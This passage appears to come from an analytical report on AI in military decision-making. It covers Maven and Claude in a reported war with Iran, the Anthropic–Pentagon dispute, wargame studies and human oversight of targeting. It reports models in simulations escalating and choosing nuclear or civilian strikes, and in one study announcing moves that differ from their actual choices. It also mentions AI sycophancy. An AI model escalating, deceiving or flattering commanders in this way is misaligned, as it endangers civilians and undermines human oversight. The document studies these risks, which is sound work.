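every day. Without the software, nobody would have read most of this material. Officers saw whatever the software summarised or ranked highly, and could have checked only a small part of the rest.

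Breaking Defense also reported that Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens a day. At roughly 700 tokens a page, 6 million pages come to about 4 billion tokens, so the two figures are compatible if the models processed some pages several times or also did other work. Neither figure measures how useful the output was.

### What Claude did

Anthropic's Claude was almost certainly part of Maven during the war against Iran. CSIS describes it as the model behind Maven's language functions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on the record that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily switch on other models on its classified systems. But the Pentagon did not say which tasks Claude carried out in the war, and the details come from unnamed sources.

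A source directly familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and bring up relevant information, while people still ran the targeting process. The Washington Post described a larger role for Maven and Claude, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Maven, powered by Claude, reportedly suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source said the pair had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

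Both accounts could be accurate. The Post's description, as summarised, covers the whole system, in which image recognition may have supplied the coordinates and another program the ranking. Summarising is also hard to separate from suggesting. If a model reads 5,000 reports and lists ten buildings that seem to matter, it has summarised the reports but also selected which buildings an officer will consider. Settling what Claude did would require the Pentagon to publish which component produced each recommendation.

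### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. In May, Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cited a New York Times report, based on accounts from US officials, that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The reported finding does not establish whether AI helped choose the target, and CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Claude in the strike.

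Al-Monitor cites media reports that the building had previously been part of a military complex. An outdated record is therefore a possible cause, even without an AI error. A database could have listed the building as military, and both people and software could have relied on the entry. Software could still have contributed if it displayed the entry without its date, or ranked the building highly because several systems had copied the same old record. Investigators would need to establish what the officer who approved the strike saw on the screen, how old that information was, and whether a newer image was available.

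*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, examined the effect of early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that the technology reduced harm to civilians, and its headline links the introduction of AI to an increase. Such an increase would not by itself show that AI caused the harm, since the number of strikes, the kind of targets or the rules for attacking them may have changed at the same time. But the lack of evidence that AI reduced harm counts against the assumption that better data automatically protects civilians. The evidence concerns an early version of Maven, long before it included language models.

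### Who may limit the model's use

Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. During renegotiation, the Pentagon wanted to remove these restrictions and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires the Pentagon's other vendors to remove Claude from products they use for Pentagon work, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using it within six months. CBS News reported that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran.

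Anthropic sued in March. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that a court in San Francisco found the exclusion excessive in August, but that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September, with one judge dissenting. The two cases rest on somewhat different legal grounds, and the Italian newspaper considers it plausible that the Supreme Court will have to decide. At the end of September the designation was still in force and OpenAI had replaced Anthropic in Maven, according to Il Foglio. Trump had just had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the two sides may still settle.

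The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree over uses that are legal but that the company doesn't want to support. The Pentagon's position has the advantage that the elected government that answers for a war decides how to fight it within the law. A commander also can't rely on a supplier who might object during an operation. According to Il Foglio, officials accused Anthropic of triggering Claude's built-in safeguards during the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and so endangering the people involved. Company executives accused the Pentagon of breaching Anthropic's guidelines. Anthropic's position has the advantage that the law may permit uses that a language model handles badly, and its developer is well placed to know which ones those are.

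Competition among AI companies may affect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic more than the courts do. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have also agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement respected limits on autonomous lethal weapons, mass surveillance of Americans and high-stakes automated decisions. If that wording binds the Pentagon, the department has accepted limits similar to those it rejected from Anthropic, and the dispute was partly about who gets to enforce them. If it only restates existing law, the Pentagon still decides how to use the technology within that law.

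Indo-Pacific Command had built AI into its whole staff, and Stephenson said that after the ban it sped up an existing plan to become "model-neutral". This protects a command from suddenly losing its tools. But a staff that has learned where one model makes mistakes can't assume that the next will make the same ones, so every change of model calls for new tests, as with COA-GPT's interchangeable components.

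Neither set of terms would have prohibited the use of Maven that officials describe, in which software proposes targets and people approve them. Anthropic's terms required a human decision on military targets, but no reporting suggests that they set a minimum time for that decision.

### How long an approval takes

Montgomery told CBS News that "a human is still in the loop," and Stephenson said that his commander requires human agency in the use of offensive weapons. Critics reply that approval means little if it happens too fast. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that debate over AI's role in the strikes distracts from how quickly militaries are giving up deliberation for speed.

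The published totals can't show how long officers took. If one officer had approved all 2,000 targets in turn, there would have been under three minutes for each. More officers working at the same time would have had longer:

$$\frac{96\times60\times k}{2{,}000}=2.88\,k\text{ minutes per target}$$

Here $k$ is the number of officers approving targets at any moment, day and night. The officials have not published this number.

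| Officers approving at once | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 58 minutes |

The average also covers very different kinds of targets. Officers may have studied a decades-old air base for years before the war, but they need to make a new decision about a missile launcher that came out of a tunnel an hour ago. Montgomery estimated that the time before the next strike could be under four hours. If most of the first 2,000 targets were fixed sites from existing plans, officers could have spent far more time on the new ones than the table implies. But they also need to recheck old files, as the school in Minab may show.

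Cukor's percentages support a faster pace. If an analyst used to spend ten hours on a target and only 3% of that time, or 18 minutes, on analysis, software that collected all the data in advance could cut the job to 18 minutes without reducing the time for thought. However, an analyst who collects the data may notice that a photograph is three years old. A screen that has already combined the sources can hide this, much as the Marines' dashboard can hide contradictions between reports.

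The share of proposed targets that officers reject does not show how many mistakes they miss. Suppose that officers rejected 20 of 2,000 proposed targets, and that all 20 were mistakes. If the software had proposed 24 bad targets, they caught most of them. If it had proposed 200, they caught one in ten. To measure how many mistakes officers catch, the military could add known errors to the proposals in an exercise, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and count how many the officers find at the pace of the first 96 hours. The officers should not know that the errors are there, and the errors should be rare, because people check more carefully when they expect to find something.

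For the war itself, investigators would need to know how long each officer had the file open, how old the evidence on the screen was, what the officer changed, and what the strike hit. They could then compare mistakes after short and long reviews of similar targets. The targets would have to be similar because officers spend less time on easy ones, which could make quick approvals look safer than they are. Maven lets users select a target, choose a weapon and order a strike in one system, so its logs may already contain much of this information.

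## What language models recommend in simulated crises

An officer who approves targets on a screen chooses among proposals that software has already made. Since 2024, several research groups have given language models fictional crises that could turn into wars and recorded which actions the models chose. Most of the models escalated at least some of the time, but the results depend heavily on the model, the rules of the simulation and the wording of the prompt.

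### Eight nations and fourteen days

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation that later researchers adapted. It has eight invented nations, loosely modelled on real ones. Some want to change the world order and others want to keep it. In each run, one language model plays all eight nations.

1. Briefing. The software gives each nation a description of all eight, a history of events and the latest changes.
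2. Choosing. The model writes some private reasoning for the nation, then picks up to three actions from a fixed list that runs from trade talks to nuclear strikes. It can also send messages.
3. Resolving. The software adjusts figures such as military capacity, and a separate language model summarises the consequences.
4. Revealing. All nations learn what the others did at the same moment, and the next day begins.

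To score escalation, the researchers sorted the 27 available actions into six classes of severity, numbered from $x=1$ to $x=6$, and gave each class the score

$$2^x-4$$

Each action has a score, which the models are not shown: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation that opens peace talks, stages a show of force and takes one non-violent escalatory step scores 14 for the day.

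Rivera and colleagues ran five models ten times each from a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated early, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 simulated days. From the neutral start, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

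In the neutral scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, about 7% of those by GPT-4-Base, and none of those by GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. One of GPT-4-Base's strikes came with the reasoning "We have it! Let's use it."

The average score is a poor guide to which model is most dangerous. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although GPT-4 took no violent actions and Llama-2-Chat took about six per run. GPT-4 scored higher because its nations took roughly 760 actions per run, compared with 250 for Llama-2-Chat, and many small provocations raised its score. Under this formula, 30 peace talks also offset one nuclear strike.

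### Forty-eight teams of experts

Unlike Rivera and colleagues, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used human players. For *Human vs. Machine*, they recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence and research, and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

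GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefing and simulated whole teams and their discussions in 80 games per set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was also the most inclined of the three to fire on the Chinese vessels, so matching the experts more closely did not make a model safer.

Instructions could have the opposite of their intended effect. The president's three priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired on the vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities than when it didn't, perhaps because it gave more weight to the first two.

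The simulated discussions were also unlike real ones because the players made short statements and rarely disagreed. When Lamparth and colleagues described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, the choices did not change significantly. Longer discussions made the choices more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than they were.

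The experts were far from peaceful themselves. The table shows how often each kind of team acted aggressively in the second move.

| Team | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The gap between GPT-4 and the experts could easily be due to chance. The other two models were about 20 percentage points more likely than people to abandon a cautious start. All of these models are now several generations old, so both studies are more useful for their methods than as descriptions of current models.

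### Strikes on hospitals and bridges

International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilian objects from military ones and to attack only military ones. Because the law binds people and not models, an officer can break it by approving a model's suggestion. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the simulation by Rivera and colleagues to measure how often a model's suggestions would put an officer at risk of doing so.

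Drinkall ran a simulated air conflict 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Six anonymous nations fight over 14 turns, with up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five actions are strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five are strikes on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station. These strikes can be lawful but require careful judgement about the harm to civilians.

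| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Civilian strikes per run that had any | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

The fourth column, which follows from the two before it, shows that civilian strikes came in clusters. Gemini chose none in five runs out of six, but about five in each of the others. A buyer who tried it in ten runs would have a 16% chance of seeing no civilian strike at all:

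$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10}\approx0.16$$

To score moral harm, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. Average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after one answer would have missed this increase. The figures are too rough to predict real casualties, and Drinkall uses them only to compare models.

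The models largely avoided civilian targets. Six nations each take three actions in each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices per run, and picking at random would produce 42 civilian strikes. Drinkall gives no figure for human players, which would be a more useful comparison, and concedes that the list of actions, half of which use force, may have encouraged aggression.

He found little regional bias. Setting the same conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets. There were a few differences for dual-use targets, which Gemini, for example, struck 82% more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. With only ten runs per model and region, the study could have missed smaller biases. And because the nations had no real names, it could not show whether a model treats a particular country differently.

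### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

In each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next move. It announces what it will do and separately chooses its actual move, which may differ from the announcement. Both sides commit at the same time to one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software then transfers territory between the sides and reduces their forces. It also simulates accidents by replacing some nuclear-level actions with more severe ones, without telling the opponent that the change was unintended.

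At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 is the first use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out war. Against the other models, it won six of its eight games with a deadline but lost all four without one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may be aggressive in another.

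The evidence for the deadline effect is suggestive but limited. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been distributed at random among its twelve games, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The change in escalation is more convincing than the change in wins. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

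### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asks models to recommend an action to a government, which is closer to what a staff tool does. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, but they have published their scenarios and the models' answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios. In the 76 that concern escalation, the model must recommend one of three options: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

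Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers on escalation. A buyer comparing the models only on how often they advised restraint would have picked Gemini, which was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%, but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9%.

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This sounds worse than it has to be, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt would do about as well:

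$$0.85^5\approx0.44$$

But such a model would also give the same answer in at least four of five runs on 84% of prompts, and the models tested did so on 67%. On the remaining third, no answer came up more than three times. The models were therefore consistent on some questions and close to random on others. These figures imply that two officers who sent the same prompt to the same model would get different recommendations at least 29% of the time. Some of this variation may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled for every run because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

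The wording of a prompt also affects what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response, and three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. They also cite a study in which rewording a crisis prompt changed the decisions, and another in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

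The models' recommendations also depended on which country they were advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which covered foreign policy in general and found models most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain. Such differences are not necessarily errors, since a weaker state may have more reason to threaten nuclear use. But a staff that asks a model what the enemy will do next can't tell whether the answer reflects the enemy's situation or its reputation in the training data.

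### Is the game to blame?

Defenders of the technology can object that these games invite escalation. Payne's rules support this objection, because the side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and a model that made a concession would usually have lost some. Never conceding may be good play in such a game and weak evidence of how a model would advise a government.

Researchers have tested this objection only in part. Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were merely acting as military decision-makers, and the results stayed the same. But the sentences added in the nuclear benchmark show that framing affects some current models. A direct test would be to rerun Payne's game with rules that reward a settlement and check whether the models begin to make concessions.

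Another reply is that people escalate too. The choices of the 48 expert teams support this, at least for conventional force. Payne's study had no human players, so it provides no such comparison for nuclear weapons. Payne notes that no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but adds that this record is short and may be partly due to luck.

The best-tested reply to concerns about escalation is that users can reduce it with better prompts and settings. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and the share of runs with nuclear strikes fell from about six in ten to none. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

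They also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If a model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$ at the normal setting of 1, then at temperature $T$ the probability becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model picks a warning 60% of the time, a blockade 30% and a strike 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always picks the warning. Real models apply temperature to one token at a time, with a similar effect. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut Mistral's score by 48%.

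Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can partly control the problem, but the results come from one small model with ten runs per setting. Scores still rose over the 14 days, but more slowly. The study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A low temperature makes a model's choices more consistent without making them better, so if a strike had been the most probable choice, the same setting would have made it almost certain.

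Training clearly matters too. The closest thing to a test is the comparison between GPT-4-Base, with 7% nuclear strikes, and GPT-4, with none. The two models also differed in how well they followed instructions, so safety training may not explain the whole gap. Payne suspects that safety training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline. If so, it made nuclear use less likely but did not rule it out.

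### From one choice to a list of options

In all of these experiments the model made the choice or gave a single recommendation. A staff officer normally sees several options, and can change them or refuse them all. This review removes much of the danger of a rare, extreme answer, because an officer will almost certainly notice and reject an option such as a nuclear strike or an attack on a hospital.

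A steady leaning towards force is harder to catch, because it affects what is missing from the list. Suppose a tool drafts three options independently, and each has a 30% chance of avoiding escalation. In about a third of cases, the officer would see no such option:

$$0.7^3\approx0.34$$

With Gemini's 58% from the nuclear benchmark, about 7% of the lists would be one-sided. The real share would be higher if the model's leaning varied between scenarios, and the one-sided lists would be concentrated in the crises where the model leans most towards force. In Payne's games, the models made about 650 choices and none was a concession, so a tool with that tendency might never list one.

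An officer has to notice that a list of options is one-sided before rejecting it for that reason. In the crisis near Taiwan, a tool might suggest firing warning shots, jamming the militia's radios or boarding one of the boats. Jamming then looks like the moderate choice because the list omits less aggressive options, such as moving the carrier away or having Washington call Beijing. Rivera and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such advice could effectively leave the model in charge.

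None of these experiments can measure how strong this effect is, because no people chose from the models' lists. The West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice, but this offers limited reassurance because they could always see both possible answers.

The game that Lamparth and colleagues designed could measure the effect directly. Some expert teams would receive three options from a model, some would receive three that other experts had balanced, and the rest would receive the full list of actions. If the teams with the model's options fired on the boats more often than the others, those options would have influenced their decisions even though every team was free to reject what it received.

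A simple precaution is to require every list of options to include one without force, which ordinary software can check. That option also has to be serious, because two vague sentences about diplomacy beside two detailed plans of attack would not be a real alternative.

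## Where advice ends and command begins

The models in the simulated crises chose actions for a government. The best-known attempt to have software command armed forces is Chinese, and it also exists only in simulation.

### The virtual commander

Researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, in Shijiazhuang, have built what the press calls an AI commander. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (2024) that it holds supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of China's People's Liberation Army. An AI commander is a system that chooses a course of action and issues orders to forces without a person choosing first. The Chinese program fits this definition, except that its forces are simulated.

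The virtual commander has a more modest purpose than its title suggests. It makes the commander's decisions each time a staff runs a war plan through a simulation to test it. There aren't enough human commanders available for this, according to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*. *Virtual commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) presents the program as a way to simulate a joint campaign with no person taking part. This is very likely the paper behind the press reports, since the lead author and the journal match, although the press dated it to May 2024.

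Jia and colleagues based the design on research into how experienced people decide in practice, often by recognising a familiar situation. The framework combines a model of the commander's thinking, a model of the commander's behaviour and a simulation model.

EurAsian Times reports that the default personality is a calm, seasoned strategist who forms plans quickly by recalling similar situations. Researchers can adjust it to resemble a particular general, such as Peng Dehuai, who took bold risks in the Korean War, or the more cautious Lin Biao. They also limit the program's memory, and it deletes some stored information when that memory is full. These limits suit a stand-in for a human being, who forgets things and has habits, but they would be strange choices in a system meant to command real troops as well as possible.

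No public account describes the virtual commander as using a language model, and a memory of past cases could equally well run on older techniques. The program has reportedly recognised new threats and changed its plans without human help. But the public accounts include no results against human commanders and no test of whether it decides as Peng or Lin would have. If it doesn't, a plan that works well in the simulation has been tested with a virtual commander that doesn't behave like any real one.

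The software is kept in the laboratory for political reasons at least as much as technical ones. Chen explains that, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. Allowing software to send divisions into battle would give it a power that the Party denies even to its generals. This restriction concerns headquarters, while drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire.

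Chinese officials have since repeated that people must command. An article published on 31 December 2024 in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, argued that AI lacks self-awareness and must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, called for "human primacy" and warned against letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions, as TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reported. He was commenting on American policy, so his remarks were also a criticism of a rival.

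Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep its promise not to let AI replace commanders. He notes that PLA Daily's writers would let machines sort data, draft options and speed up the process, while the commander keeps final authority and responsibility. An army could follow this division of work exactly and still leave its commanders very little to decide.

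### Agent Network and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Two American projects have names that suggest software is in command. One of them, Agent Network, was introduced in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 as a priority project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. In June, the Pentagon promised that the agents would not select or strike targets autonomously. If that holds, the software has no authority of its own.

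The word "select" is ambiguous, however, because an agent that decides what to show an officer already narrows the choice of targets. The Pentagon presumably means that a person makes the final selection, but it hasn't said publicly which smaller steps the agents may take without asking. An agent that redirected a surveillance drone from one building to another, for example, would decide what the commander sees next, even though it hadn't struck anything.

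The Autonomous Warfare Command is an organisation of people and will be led by a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and wants it to spread drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). It is to have "service-like authorities", which normally means the power to buy equipment and train people as the Army or Navy does.

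*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems in large numbers. The memo includes a plan to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December, and adds that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation follows. As Vincent reports it, the memo gives no command authority to software.

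The new command could still affect how many decisions software makes, because Hegseth wants large numbers of drones. One officer can choose a target for each of four drones, but if the officer has 400, software has to make most of the choices.

### Six tests

The following six tests for whether a system advises or commands are based on what happens when people use it. Neither the system's name nor the name on its orders shows which it does.

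1. Who sets the aim? A commander who wants the brigade across the river by nightfall has set one. Software that gives up the crossing to save fuel has replaced it with another.
2. Who produces the options? Whoever drafts the list also decides what is missing from it.
3. Who chooses? A person may pick a plan, change it or reject them all, or the software may pick.
4. Is there time to check? This depends on how long a check takes, as well as on how long the officer has.
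5. What happens if nobody answers? The system can wait, or it can go ahead.
6. Who is answerable? There should be a person who had the power to prevent a mistake and the information to recognise it.

Software is in command if it makes the choice itself, or if its choice takes effect when nobody responds. When a human makes the choice, the other tests show how meaningful that choice is.

### One message at the river

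The invented brigade has begun to cross at the northern ford, and its patrol is still watching the bridge. At 14:05 the patrol radios that the armoured vehicles have driven away and that it can't see under the bridge. Crossing by the bridge would now be much faster, unless the explosive charges are still in place.

Suppose first that the software only offers plans. Its options are to carry on at the ford, send the leading battalion over the bridge, or send engineers to inspect the bridge while the others keep crossing at the ford. The operations officer calls the patrol, which takes five minutes, and learns that nobody saw the enemy remove any charges. At 14:20 the commander sends the engineers. If nobody had read the proposals, the brigade would have carried on at the ford. This caution takes 15 minutes, during which the enemy might come back.

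Under a veto arrangement, the software announces at 14:05 that the leading battalion will turn towards the bridge at 14:06 unless somebody objects. Checking the plan takes a five-minute call, so the officer has to object on a suspicion or let the order go ahead. Objecting to everything that can't be checked in time turns the system back into an adviser, but an officer who objects only to obvious mistakes will let this plan through, because nothing about it looks wrong.

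If the software commands, the order goes out at once. The commander has set the aim and perhaps some limits, such as a ban on bridges that engineers haven't inspected. The commander learns of the move from the map and can still cancel the order. If that doesn't happen, the last safeguard is the captain in the leading tank, who may see wires under the bridge and stop. Driverless vehicles would remove this safeguard too.

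Some invented figures separate the effect of time from the effect of silence. An officer is away or busy 20% of the time. When present, the officer catches 90% of bad plans in 15 minutes but only 50% in one minute. With a one-minute veto, the share of bad plans that go ahead is

$$0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.6$$

| Arrangement | Bad plans that go ahead | Good plans held up because nobody answered |
|---|---|---|
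| Approval needed, 15 minutes to check | 8% | 20% |
| Approval needed, one minute to check | 40% | 20% |
| One-minute veto | 60% | None |
| Software commands | 100%, unless the troops refuse | None |

Giving the officer less time to review a plan does more damage here than changing whether silence counts as approval. The last column supports a veto, which lets a plan proceed unless the officer rejects it. A brigade that waits for an absent officer during an attack may lose more than it would from an occasional bad plan.

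### The earlier cases compared

The table applies the six tests to systems from the earlier sections. Where no public document settles a question, the entry is inferred from how the system reportedly works.

| Case | Aim | Options | Choice | Time to check | If nobody answers | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines' ODIN dashboard | Commander | None, it combines figures | Commander | Probably enough | Old figures stay on screen | Reporting unit and commander |
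| Report on the Chinese ship | Military officials | Chatbot supplied the finding, people the response | Military officials | Almost too little | Unclear | Analyst and those who ordered the boarding |
| COA-GPT | Commander | Software | Commander | No limit in the design | No plan runs | Commander |
| Air Force DASH tools | Commander | Software | Battle manager | Often minutes | No plan goes out | Battle manager and commander |
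| Maven in the Iran war | Commander | Software proposes and ranks | Officer | Unpublished | No strike | Approving officer and commander |
| Agent Network | Commander | Software | Commander | Unpublished | Unpublished | Commander |
| Models in crisis games | Researchers, through the prompt | Usually a fixed list | Model | None | The move takes effect | Nobody, as no real forces are involved |
| Chinese virtual commander | Researchers | Software | Software | None | The order takes effect | Nobody, as no real forces are involved |

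In every system in real use, a person makes the choice. Where public records show what happens if that person doesn't respond, the action does not go ahead. These systems therefore advise. How well the person chooses depends mostly on how long they have to check the system's output, which armed forces rarely publish.

The near-boarding of the Chinese ship shows the limits of such a classification. People made every decision, and the operation still went ahead until somebody re-examined the report. A system can also move from advice to command even if its model does not improve. COA-GPT already writes orders that software can execute, so a developer could remove the approval step or replace it with a countdown. An outsider who saw only the plans would notice no difference, so buyers should check this setting after every update.

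### One error in the report and the plan

Most of the tools in the earlier sections either described the situation or proposed what to do about it. Maven and Agent Network bring both jobs into one system, which saves copying but means a single mistake can spoil both the report and the plan.

At the river, a language model might turn the patrol's message into "bridge clear of enemy". A planning tool given this line would sensibly propose crossing there. When the commander compares the plan with the report, they agree because the plan was based on the report, and both omit the charges.

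The commander loses a useful warning this way. Suppose the question is whether the charges are still in place, and that the report gets it wrong 10% of the time. If a separate planner works from the patrol's own messages and is also wrong 10% of the time, independently, the two will disagree in 18% of cases, and somebody will call the patrol. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1}=\frac{0.01}{0.82}\approx1.2\%$$

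If the plan relies on the report, the two always agree, and the chance of an error stays at 10%. Real staffs do worse than the separate planner in this example, because their members read the same summaries and talk to each other. But an intelligence officer and an operations officer who dislike each other's conclusions can still find a mistake that a single program would repeat.

The mistake can also start with the commander. In June 2026 a PLA Daily article warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear even when it is plainly wrong. The writers considered this far more dangerous in war than in daily life because it can erode the quality of command decisions, according to the South China Morning Post. If a commander asks whether a bridge is finally open, the AI may report that it is and then propose a plan to use it, and both will seem to confirm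 what the commander only hoped was true.

Using one model for the report and another for the plan helps only a little if the planning model is given only the report, and more if it is also given the patrol's message. Software could also print the facts a plan depends on, with their source and age. For the bridge plan it might print "assumes no charges, last seen 06:40, removal not observed". An officer can check that line with one call. A staff could also have one person read some of the original messages before seeing any proposal.

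### What the American directive covers

The main American policy on human control of weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons that use lethal force before development and again before use.

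The Pentagon last revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) considered that revision more of a clarification than a change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026, due within 90 days, and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to be public, so this section describes the 2023 rules.

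The directive covers weapon systems, and a planning program isn't one, so advice falls largely outside it. If Maven ranks 50 buildings and an officer picks one, the officer has selected the target under the directive's definition, regardless of how the list was produced or whether the officer looked at it for an hour or three seconds.

Under these definitions, if the software at the river sends armed drones to attack without anyone choosing the targets, the drones and the software together form an autonomous weapon system. If it sends the same order to tank crews, they are the operators, and the directive probably doesn't apply. A machine that commanded a brigade of human soldiers could therefore fall outside the main American policy on autonomy. CSIS wants to close part of this gap by treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

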